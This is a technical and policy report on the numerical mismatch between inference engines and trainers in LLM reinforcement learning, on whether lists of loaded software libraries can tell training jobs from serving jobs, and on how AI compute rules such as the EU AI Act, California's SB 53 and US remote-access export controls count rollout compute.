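*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is better understood as an optimization problem, and that developers can fix it by scheduling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This is consistent with the VeXact results, because rounding can be the source of the error while the size of the updates affects how much it harms training.

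### Correcting the loss

The correction that Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed keeps both programs and changes how much each token counts. It builds on importance sampling, a standard method in statistics. Suppose the engine picks token a with probability q(a), the trainer's probability is p(a), and f(a) is the token's contribution to the update. Multiplying each contribution by p(a)/q(a) gives the right average:

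Σ q(a) × [p(a) / q(a)] × f(a) = Σ p(a) × f(a)

The correction gives less weight to tokens that the engine picks too often and more weight to those it picks too rarely. But a few ratios can be enormous. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that the exact correction made their bound on the error of an update more than twenty times as large as it was with no correction.

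Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the ratio at a constant C:

w_t = min(p_train / p_rollout, C)

With C = 2, a token with probabilities of 0.30 in the trainer and 0.20 in the engine gets a weight of 1.5. A token with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 has a ratio of 5, which is capped at 2. The cap leaves a small bias. The weight also applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't correct for how often the engine produced the text before that token.

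Trainers can combine this correction with the similar one for stale rollouts. If p_old is the trainer's probability under the weights that wrote the rollout, and p_new is its probability under the current weights, then

p_new / p_rollout = (p_new / p_old) × (p_old / p_rollout)

The ratio p_new / p_old measures staleness, and p_old / p_rollout measures the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan found that the mismatch stays about the same size throughout training, while staleness grows with every update until the engine receives new weights.

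They also tested how well the correction handles each. A small model learned an arithmetic game for 40 steps, starting from 8.2 percent accuracy:

| Engine | No correction | Truncated importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, current weights | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| 16-bit, weights from before training | 0.2% | 20.9% |

The model reached 46.5 percent with a 16-bit engine and current weights. The correction therefore removed most of the harm from low precision but much less of the harm from old weights.

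A trainer can also drop suspicious data instead of reweighting it. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics problems, describes a test that judges each whole answer by the geometric mean of its token ratios, so that long answers don't fail just because they are long. A steady gap of 0.001 per token gives a mean of 1.001 at any length. In the VeXact study, capping token weights and also rejecting rollouts with a large total gap gave results close to those of training without any mismatch. But rejection also discards some useful rollouts, and without an exact engine to compare against, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

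Reweighting isn't enough when the trainer computes gradients for a different expert than the engine used, because the update still changes the wrong weights. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek dealt with this in V3.2 by recording which experts the engine chose and making the trainer use the same ones, as Cursor later did for Composer 2. DeepSeek also recorded which unlikely tokens the engine had excluded from sampling. Both methods pass more data between the programs without merging any code.

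The correction even lets developers make the two programs differ more. Low-precision rollouts are faster, and Gholipour and colleagues describe several methods that deliberately increase the mismatch to gain speed, then correct for it. The GLM-5.1 test, which used an 8-bit model in vLLM and a 16-bit model in the trainer, shows how much the two programs can differ in a large run.

### Making the arithmetic identical

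The other response starts with batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines described in 2025. They add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so a request gets the same result whether it runs alone or with fifty others. vLLM and SGLang both adopted such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate training runs using them had identical curves. This reproducibility is useful for experiments, but it doesn't remove the mismatch, because an engine and a trainer can each give the same result every time and still differ from each other.

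vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from November 2025, describes how the developers of vLLM and the training library TorchTitan worked to get matching results from training and inference. They checked every kernel in the forward pass and imported vLLM's forward kernels into the trainer. Because vLLM doesn't need a backward pass, they had to write new backward code for them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward over 100 steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower. The two programs still had separate copies of the model code, and a small change to either could bring the mismatch back.

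Batch-invariant kernels also don't help when the engine and the trainer split the model differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this with kernels that always add in the same tree-shaped order. They first released the work in November 2025. Suppose a result is the sum of eight parts, a to h. One GPU would normally add them from left to right, while two GPUs would each add four parts and then combine the totals. The new kernels always compute

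((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

With two GPUs, each computes one of the outer brackets, and with four, each computes one inner pair. The order of addition is the same in both cases, so the results are rounded the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen, Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two types of NVIDIA GPU, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000. They ran the same prompts with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12 configurations normally gave 12 different answers to each competition problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of different answers to about eight, and the tree-based kernels reduced it to one.

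They then compared vLLM, which split the same Qwen model over four L40S GPUs, with FSDP, which did not use tensor parallelism. Every token had exactly the same probability in both. In a small GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached 0.73, compared with 0.60 for ordinary kernels. The run used only 256 training questions and 64 test questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

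To get this result, the researchers had to put their own kernels into both vLLM and FSDP, give both the same attention code, and switch off some of vLLM's optimizations. For several other operations, they made FSDP use vLLM's kernels.

### IsoExec

Jiang and the SkyRL team built IsoExec to connect vLLM to Megatron. The two programs share a definition of the model and an "execution contract", which lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel for each operation, the number format and the order of addition. At startup, each program installs the kernels that the contract specifies. IsoExec then compares fingerprints of the two programs' copies of the contract and checks that the right kernels are running. Settings that can't affect the result, such as memory sizes, may differ.

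The contract allows the trainer and the engine to use different kernels for some operations if the developers have shown that the results match exactly. Matching probabilities therefore don't prove that two programs share all their software.

Jiang tested IsoExec on eight H100 GPUs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Over 50 steps, the average step took 1,534 seconds, 25 percent longer than the 1,225 seconds with SkyRL's normal software. Generation slowed by 31 percent and training by 19 percent.

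| System | Test | Cost of matching arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and TorchTitan | Full training run, 1.7-billion-parameter model, one machine | 2.4 times slower |
| Tree-based kernels | Generation only, 8-billion-parameter model, four H20 GPUs | 22 to 63% more time |
| IsoExec | Full training step, 35-billion-parameter model, eight H100 GPUs | 25% more time |

The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they are evidence against the February 2026 warning by Li, Xu and colleagues that making results identical would reduce throughput catastrophically. Running for a quarter longer is expensive on a large cluster, but some developers may accept it to keep a run from collapsing.

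### Which response developers use

Correcting the loss appears to be much more common. Yu and colleagues call importance sampling the standard remedy. Within weeks of their first post, Yao, Liu and colleagues listed slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF as having added the truncated version. In Hugging Face's March 2026 survey, eight of the sixteen libraries had some form of importance-sampling correction, optional in two. The survey doesn't count SkyRL among the eight. It lists the correction as a remedy for stale rollouts, so the count doesn't show how many developers use it against the mismatch.

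GPU time is one likely reason. The correction needs the trainer's probabilities for the rollout, which many trainers already calculate. Where they don't, the extra forward pass would add about 12 percent to the GPU time in the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model. Matching kernels also does not prevent stale rollouts, so a developer with separate pools would normally still need a correction or a limit on staleness.

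Exact arithmetic also makes failures easier to trace. If the training and inference programs match, a developer can rule out a mismatch as the cause when a new algorithm or kernel goes wrong. Some teams may therefore use exact arithmetic mainly for testing, or to choose the thresholds for a correction. But interest extends beyond small prototypes. The VeXact paper reports that DeepSeek developed faster batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, which reduces the slowdown from this approach.

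Sharing code also has practical benefits. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compiling the model once for both the trainer and the vLLM generator cut 36 seconds from startup. SkyRL tx shares even more code by using a single engine for both training and inference.

The direction of the sharing affects which packages appear in a software record. In the TorchTitan experiment, the trainer ran vLLM's code, so vLLM could appear in the record of a process that computes gradients. In VeXact, the rollout engine uses the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer. In either case, a list of packages for each process would distinguish the trainer from the rollout engine less clearly than it does with ordinary vLLM and FSDP.

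Even in these systems, the training and inference programs share mainly the forward pass. IsoExec keeps vLLM's request scheduler and cache manager for inference and Megatron's software for training. Only the trainer needs backward kernels, gradients and optimizer state, so a record of which kernels ran could still distinguish it from the inference engine.

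## What a list of loaded libraries shows about a job

An observer who infers a job's workload type from its software relies on four premises:

1. Training and serving each need functions that the other does not.
2. Particular libraries supply those functions.
3. A job loads only the libraries it needs.
4. The list of libraries is accurate and complete.

If all four premises hold, the list shows whether the job trains or serves. Part of the first premise is that only serving needs fast text generation, which is no longer true because reinforcement learning needs it as much as a chat service does. The rest of that premise, that training needs a backward pass and serving does not, is nearly always true. The exceptions are services that also train an adapter or a draft model, and researchers who now train language models with forward passes alone.

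### Training without a backward pass

One such method, evolution strategies, dates from the 1970s. A program makes slightly altered copies of a model, tests each copy, and shifts the weights toward the alterations that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step goes as follows:

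1. The program adds random noise to every weight. Copy n has the weights θ + σε_n, where θ stands for the current weights, ε_n for a set of normally distributed random numbers, and σ for the size of the noise.
2. Each copy answers prompts, and the program scores the answers, which gives copy n a reward R_n.
3. The program rescales the rewards to Z_n = (R_n − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. It updates the weights, using N for the number of copies and α for the learning rate:

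θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

Suppose a model has a single weight of 1.0, and two copies of it add noise of +1 and −1, scaled by σ = 0.1. Their weights are 1.1 and 0.9. If they earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, and the update is α × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = α. The program raises the weight toward the copy with the higher reward without computing a gradient.

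In a real model, the noise changes billions of weights at once, so a single reward carries very little information about any one of them. Many researchers therefore assumed that the method could not work on large models. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies per step on models with a few million weights at most, but Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per step.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 31.2 to 66.8 percent accuracy, compared with 55.1 percent for the best reinforcement-learning run. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on one dataset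 and did not thoroughly check whether the model deteriorates as training continues. As the paper's title indicates, models trained this way can lose earlier abilities.

The method needs little more memory than serving does, because a program can regenerate each copy's noise from a random seed instead of storing it. *DART-ES* (2026), a variant that accounts for each question's difficulty, stores only the seeds, the rewards and one layer's noise at a time, beyond what inference needs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore take little more than the 14 gigabytes for its weights, plus the key-value cache, compared with 112 gigabytes when training with Adam.

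In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained models inside vLLM itself. They use noise in the form of a LoRA adapter rather than independent noise for every weight, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs as few as 8,192 random numbers. vLLM can then run many altered copies of a model side by side, as it does with users' adapters. A module added to vLLM's worker processes updates the weights.

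Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a 4-billion-parameter model on math questions, with 2,048 copies per step. Its average score on five tests rose from 28.0 to 41.4, the same average as another team's published results from a comparable reinforcement-learning run. The evolution-strategies model scored higher than the reinforcement-learning model on one test (75.8 against 67.4) but lower on another (31.3 against 40.1).

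A related approach needs only two evaluations per step. The program picks a random direction d in which to change the weights, measures the model's error L after a small move of size h each way, and updates the weights according to the difference:

c = [L(θ + hd) − L(θ − hd)] / 2h

θ_new = θ − αcd

In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) send both evaluations to vLLM as ordinary inference requests. The main weights stay frozen, and each request attaches its own small adapter, so vLLM can process the evaluations in the same GPU batch as users' requests. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a training step took 92.99 milliseconds, compared with 91.93 milliseconds for the same requests without training.

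In tests with simulated user traffic, the weight updates reduced the server's throughput on users' requests by about 1 percent. Li and Ding compared this with a server that was already running similar background requests, so the figure excludes the slowdown from the background requests themselves. Learning is also slow. A 1.3-billion-parameter model took 20,000 steps to reach 91 percent accuracy on a simple test of whether a movie review is positive.

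The library list for either system would show vLLM, its dependencies and some custom code, but no training library. A record of which GPU kernels ran would not reveal the training either, because neither system runs backward kernels. Such jobs are probably rare. The large training runs described in earlier sections all used gradients, and most of the work on evolution strategies for language models is less than two years old.

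### The training functions inside vLLM

The second premise is that each type of workload gets its functions from particular libraries. According to PyPI Stats' *vllm* page, version 0.12.0 of vLLM requires 57 other packages, including PyTorch, Transformers and Ray. PyTorch can compute gradients for almost any model written in it and includes Adam, other optimizers and FSDP. Every ordinary installation of vLLM therefore includes enough software to train a model.

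Developers can't easily remove PyTorch from vLLM. The installation guide hosted by Mintlify lists one exact PyTorch version, 2.10.0, and according to a reply on vLLM's forum, vLLM compiles its own GPU code against a specific version. vLLM has a script that deletes PyTorch from its list of requirements, but vLLM still runs on PyTorch after the script is used. Kaichao You explains in *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64* that the script is for users who have already installed their own build of PyTorch.

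Once vLLM is on the list, PyTorch, Transformers and Ray reveal almost nothing more about the workload type. Megatron-LM and Apex are more informative because few serving jobs need them. DeepSpeed is less informative than those two because it also includes inference tools. JAX is ambiguous, like PyTorch, because Google's Tunix can use it for both training and generation.

A company may also write its own software. Hugging Face mentions Forge, the framework that the Chinese company MiniMax used to train its M2.5 model on up to millions of samples a day. If a company uses its own engine and trainer, its list could be complete and accurate but contain no names that an outsider recognizes. The observer would have to ask what each program does.

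Software that resembles a known program is easier to identify. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes a "fuzzy hash" of each program on a cluster. Changing one character in a file completely changes an ordinary hash, but similar files have similar fuzzy hashes, which the tool compares on a scale from 0 to 100. This can reveal that an unnamed program is a modified copy of a public one, but it can't identify a program that doesn't resemble any known one.

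### Installed, loaded and called

A library is installed if its files are on the disk, loaded once a running process has read it into memory, and called when the process runs one of its functions. The third premise, that a job loads only what it needs, does not distinguish between these three facts.

Suppose a company starts a chat service from the container image it also uses for reinforcement learning, which has both vLLM and Megatron-LM installed. The process loads vLLM and PyTorch but not Megatron-LM, and calls only the functions for the forward pass. The list of loaded libraries would suggest serving, even though the list of installed packages would suggest training.

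Developers have good reasons to install more software than a single job needs. AReaL's project file has a single option that installs "training packages + vLLM inference". In the forum thread *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a user with an image for model training asks how to add vLLM to it for preparing datasets and running benchmarks. Every job started from that image would have both training and inference software installed. vLLM's requirements include the client packages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, although a vLLM server can run without contacting either company.

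On many research clusters, users choose software with "module" commands, which make an installed package available to a job. Some sites record these commands to measure software use. Jakobsche and colleagues consider these records unreliable because the system may load a module by default, another module may require it, or the user may have copied an old job script. Thomas, Stephey and colleagues add in *Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer* (2021) that many users put module commands in a file that runs whenever they log in, so the record shows the module even if they never run the software.

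A list of the libraries each process actually loads avoids these errors, but it can't show which parts of a library the process uses. Importing PyTorch loads its code for gradients and optimizers even if the process never uses it, so PyTorch could appear in the list both for a process that trains and for one that only generates text.

A record of function calls would resolve many of these cases. *Library function tracking with XALT* (2016) describes an extension to XALT, the monitoring tool used at Argonne, that tracks the functions a program calls as well as the libraries it links to. For a PyTorch job, the most useful entries would be calls to the backward pass and the optimizer step.

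### What the recording tools miss

The fourth premise depends on how a site collects its list. Thomas and colleagues built a tool for NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main scientific computing center. The tool adds a few lines of code to each Python process. When the process ends, this code checks which packages the process imported and reports any on a list of about 50.

A process that crashes or runs out of time never reaches this step. This matters little in a survey of what scientists use, but it could matter more for classifying AI jobs. A long training run may continue until its time limit, and a server usually runs until someone stops it, so the tool could miss both.

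To avoid thousands of duplicate reports, NERSC's tool and SIREN record only the first process of a parallel job, as XALT does on Polaris. In a reinforcement-learning job, that process may only coordinate the others and load neither the inference engine nor the trainer.

Lost messages are a much smaller problem. NERSC ran test jobs every day from October 2020 to May 2021 and lost none of their reports, while SIREN's first trial had missing fields in about 0.02 percent of jobs. XALT and SIREN also can't attach to statically linked programs, which carry their libraries inside them. According to XALT's documentation, a site can still track these programs if it builds them with XALT's linker.

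### How far an inference engine shifts the odds

Since none of the premises holds without exception, a library can only make one workload type more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures how much. For an inference engine, it is the share of serving jobs that load one divided by the share of training jobs that load one. An observer multiplies the odds that the job is serving, as they stood before seeing the list, by this ratio:

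new odds of serving = old odds × P(engine | serving) / P(engine | training)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of serving jobs and 5 percent of training jobs load an inference engine, and that an observer initially considers the two kinds of job equally likely. A serving job is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely as a training job to load an engine, so a job with an engine has a 95 percent chance of being a serving job. Now suppose reinforcement learning becomes common and 60 percent of training jobs load an engine. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6, and the chance falls to about 61 percent, even though serving jobs haven't changed.

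| Training jobs that load an engine | Likelihood ratio | Chance of serving if the job has an engine | Chance of training if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 89% |

In the second case, the absence of an engine is still good evidence of training. 40 percent of training jobs lack an engine, compared with 5 percent of serving jobs, a ratio of 8 to 1.

The share of serving jobs on the cluster also matters. If nine in ten jobs are serving jobs, an observer who hasn't seen a job's library list would be 90 percent sure that it is a serving job. In the second case, finding an inference engine on the list raises this only to 93 percent.

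vLLM brings in PyTorch, Transformers and Ray, so finding those three next to it adds almost no evidence. An observer therefore can't multiply the likelihood ratios for all four as if they were independent.

The evidence is more lopsided for a distributed optimizer, which divides the optimizer's state among many GPUs. Suppose 40 percent of training jobs and 1 percent of serving jobs use one, counting rollout servers as training jobs because they belong to a training pipeline. Starting from even odds, a job that uses one has a 98 percent chance of being a training job. If a job doesn't use one, the chance that it is serving rises only from 50 to 62 percent. The training jobs without one include rollout servers, which don't need an optimizer however large the training run they supply.

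These figures apply only when the optimizer is in use, which a loaded library doesn't guarantee. verl, for example, loads the training library even in processes that only run the reference model.

### Nine jobs and their likely libraries

The table applies this to nine kinds of job, assuming that the operator uses common open-source software and that the record covers every process in the job.

| Job | Likely libraries | What the list suggests | What the job does |
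|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | PyTorch, Megatron-LM, Apex | Training | Trains a model |
| Chat service | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, Ray | Serving | Answers users |
| Colocated reinforcement learning | verl, vLLM, Megatron-LM, PyTorch, Ray | Training | Generates rollouts and trains on them |
| Separate rollout server | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, Ray | Serving | Generates rollouts for a trainer elsewhere |
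| Model evaluation | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, perhaps a benchmark package | Serving | Tests a model |
| Synthetic-data generation | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, Ray | Serving | Writes text for later training |
| Teacher model in distillation | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers | Serving | Supplies answers or scores to train another model |
| LoRA service | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, perhaps PEFT | Serving, or fine-tuning if PEFT appears | Answers users with adapters that are already trained |
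| Evolution strategies | vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers, Ray | Serving | Trains a model |

Seven of the nine jobs could have nearly the same list: vLLM and its dependencies. Only two of the seven, the chat service and the LoRA service, respond to users. The list is reliable for pre-training and for the colocated job, where the training software is in the same record.

Model evaluation doesn't fit either workload type well because it changes no weights and has no users. Developers often evaluate a model several times during training, so the test may be a step in a training pipeline, but a company may also run the same test on a finished model before buying it. The libraries would be identical in both cases. An evaluation could look like training if the developer runs it from an image that also contains the trainer, as the forum user planned to.

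In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher may generate answers for the student to imitate. In on-policy distillation, which Hugging Face compares to GRPO, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores them with a forward pass. The teacher's weights stay fixed in both versions, so a teacher that runs as a separate job doesn't receive the frequent weight updates that help to identify a rollout server, and its record looks like that of any other server.

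Programs use PEFT, the fine-tuning package, both to train LoRA adapters and to load ones that are already trained. An observer who treats PEFT as proof of training would therefore mistake a service that only uses trained adapters to answer its customers for a training job.

### What library lists are good for

Despite these failures, library lists have advantages, one of which is that they take little time to collect. *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer* (Papka, Vishwanath and Simini, 2025) measured how much XALT slows down programs on Polaris. Importing one library took 1.74 seconds with XALT and 1.50 without it, and importing 95 libraries took 19.1 seconds instead of 13.0. This delay occurs only when the program starts, so it hardly matters for a job that runs for hours.

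XALT covers nearly all Python jobs on Polaris, including those that use software the users installed themselves. Most PyTorch users there install their own. Papka and colleagues counted 160 who relied on their own environments and 110 who used Argonne's standard one, alone or alongside their own. A record limited to the center's own software would have missed much of this use.

The lists also separate AI from most other computing. Typical simulations of molecules or galaxies don't need vLLM, and few need PyTorch. NERSC used its import records to count more than 1,000 PyTorch users between May and November 2024. Anyone applying a rule about AI workloads could use such a list to exclude most jobs on a scientific cluster before examining the rest. On a cluster that a company rents only to run language models, this would exclude almost no jobs.

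Many of the remaining jobs are also easy to classify. A job that uses Megatron-LM's distributed optimizer on thousands of GPUs is almost certainly training a model, whether or not it also loads vLLM. The difficult jobs are those that load an inference engine and show no sign of a trainer.

For that group, settings and function calls are more informative than package names. In the vLLM interface that Hao and colleagues describe, the option `weight_transfer_config` and repeated calls to `start_weight_update` would identify many rollout servers. They would not reveal a teacher model or a job that generates synthetic data, because the weights don't change in either case.

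A supercomputing center can collect some of a job's settings and call records itself. A cloud provider with the limited access that Heim and colleagues describe would have to ask the customer for them or rely on hardware measurements.

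## How rules define training and where rollouts fall

The gaps in library lists matter more for some rules than for others. A rule about training has to define training and specify what evidence an operator or cloud provider must give. A law can define training correctly and still fail on the evidence, for example if it counts rollouts as training but relies on records that list them as serving.

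### Life-cycle stages and customer declarations

Heim and colleagues sort AI workloads by the stage they belong to in a model's life:

- Design: researchers experiment with architectures, algorithms and datasets.
- Training: the model learns from a large dataset. This is pre-training.
- Enhancement: the developer refines the trained model with a smaller dataset, sometimes by reinforcement learning.
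- Deployment: people use the model.

Rollouts are generated only for reinforcement learning, so they should fall under enhancement. But Heim and colleagues also define a workload as a computational task "defined by a specific instance of software" on particular hardware. By that definition, a pool of vLLM servers and a pool of Megatron-LM trainers are separate workloads, and the vLLM servers, taken alone, do the same work as a deployed model.

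The paper sketches a procedure that a cloud provider could follow:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects measurements, such as network traffic, from workloads of known type on that hardware.
3. It uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier.
4. It verifies the identity of each customer who wants such hardware and asks what the hardware is for, or what each large workload is. It then checks the answer with the classifier and investigates doubtful cases.

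The declaration concerns a workload's purpose, not its libraries, but an honest customer with a separate rollout pool could still run into trouble. If the customer declares the pool as enhancement, a classifier that recognizes text generation may label it deployment, and the mismatch would prompt an investigation. If the customer declares it as inference, the declaration matches the label and nobody investigates. Both declarations are true, but enhancement is more informative and causes more work. A provider could avoid this by adding a category for rollouts or by asking where the generated text goes.

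Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably detect large-scale pre-training and inference. They don't extend that judgment to enhancement.

### What the laws count

The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. According to Heim and colleagues, the order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. A threshold for "a training run" leaves open whether rollouts count as part of it.

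Three rules now in force give clearer answers:

| Rule | Threshold | Do rollouts count? | Does private synthetic data count? | Does fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ operations | Yes, by inference | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Probably, as part of reinforcement learning | Unclear | Yes |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 12,000,000 units of chip capacity | The use makes no difference | The use makes no difference | The use makes no difference |

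The European definition is the most detailed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to interpret the act.

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) defines "training compute" in two ways. When a developer assesses whether a model carries systemic risk, the term means cumulative compute, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. For other models, it means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

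The annex's instructions on synthetic data fit rollouts closely, though it doesn't mention reinforcement learning. If a developer trains on generated data that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that produced the data, including those for data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the forward passes for all 100. Rollouts are also generated text that a model trains on, and most developers keep them private.

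Discarded rollouts can add a lot of computation. With DAPO, a single step in the ROSE study could need 5.7 times the usual number of rollouts. For each token the trainer uses in such a step, generation takes 5.7 × 2N = 11.4N operations, nearly twice the 6N for training.

Developers may leave some other computation out of the cumulative total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
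- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

These exclusions do not follow the division between training and serving software. A developer using PPO need not count the compute for training the critic, because the critic is a value function, even though training it requires a training library and a backward pass. The same developer should count the compute for rollouts, which need only an inference engine. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher is excluded, but the compute used to generate its answers for the student counts if those answers stay private. Ai2 publishes its training datasets, so the GPU time it spent generating synthetic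 data may not count, whereas a company that did the same work and kept the data private would have to count it.

It is less clear whether rollouts count under the narrow meaning. They could be considered preparation, because the trainer computes gradients from its own forward and backward passes, but without rollouts it would have nothing to compute an update from. The annex discusses synthetic data only in connection with cumulative compute, which favors leaving rollouts out of the narrow count. Evolution strategies are a clearer case because they compute updates directly from the scores of generated answers, so the forward passes that generate those answers should count under both meanings.

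Whether a company has any legal duties can depend on whether rollouts count as training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is 10²⁴. A company then runs reinforcement learning with 9 × 10²³ operations in the trainer and 3 × 10²³ in the inference engine. It becomes a provider only if the rollouts count, because they bring its total to 1.2 × 10²⁴.

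As evidence, the Commission accepts the developer's own estimate, with documented assumptions, if it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The developer may work from the hardware or from the model:

C = N × L × H × U

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the hardware formula, N is the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the average utilization. In the model formula, P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

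Both formulas can miscount rollout compute. The model formula covers only tokens that go through the trainer. If the trainer uses every rollout once, the formula gives 6PD for reinforcement learning, but the real total is 8PD. The missing 2PD is 33 percent of the reported figure, just outside the permitted error. The error is usually a smaller share of the total once pre-training is included. The hardware formula requires a separate utilization figure for the rollout GPUs, which was about 8 percent in the earlier worked example. A developer who instead entered the share of time that the GPUs were busy, which many monitoring tools also call utilization, could overstate rollout compute more than tenfold.

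Neither method involves a list of libraries. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of these obligations since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 counts compute by training stage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning requires rollouts, so the natural reading of the threshold includes them. It is less certain whether the threshold covers generating synthetic data for pre-training, because that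 happens before the original run and doesn't modify the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also targets developers of the largest models. The version the legislature passed in June set its main threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, together with a minimum cost, and added a separate test for models distilled from larger ones. That threshold raises the same question about rollouts as the executive order's.

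### A rule that covers both training and running models

U.S. export controls long restricted shipments of advanced chips but did not bar foreign data centers from renting the same chips remotely to customers who could not import them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 official opinion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, wants to limit access to computing power for "training or running" advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance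 to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

For a chip, this measure is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100's value is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. A customer using 800 H100s exceeds it whether the chips are pre-training a model, generating rollouts or answering chatbot users.

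Applying the rule still requires deciding which machines to count together. The rule combines the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A rollout pool in one country and a trainer in another might qualify if the operator moves work freely between them. It is less clear whether they qualify if they exchange only rollouts and weight updates, as Composer 2's inference clusters and trainer did.

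The bureau makes one exception based on purpose, for commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A list of software libraries might not distinguish a recommender from a language model, because both can run on PyTorch. For the main requirement, the bureau expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

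### Proposed treaties that restrict training

Workload type would matter more under some proposed international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them set limits on compute, in papers led by Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre:

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Limits on computing speed |
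|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ operations | None given | None given |
| Scher | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Regulated above 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Regulated above 10¹⁷ operations per second, prohibited above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Regulated above 10¹⁸ operations per second, prohibited above 10²⁰ |

The other four, including one by Baker and colleagues, focus on verification and do not set the thresholds. Anyone using their methods would still have to decide whether rollouts count.

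*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, separates training from use most sharply. They would prefer to limit models by capability and use compute as a substitute. Because many developers have already released their models' weights, they accept that a treaty can't stop people from using these models. They do think it can prevent large modifications, and the agreement limits post-training of models that existed before it to 10²³ operations. A GPU generating text with an older model could therefore be doing something the treaty doesn't restrict or contributing to something it prohibits, depending on whether a trainer uses the text.

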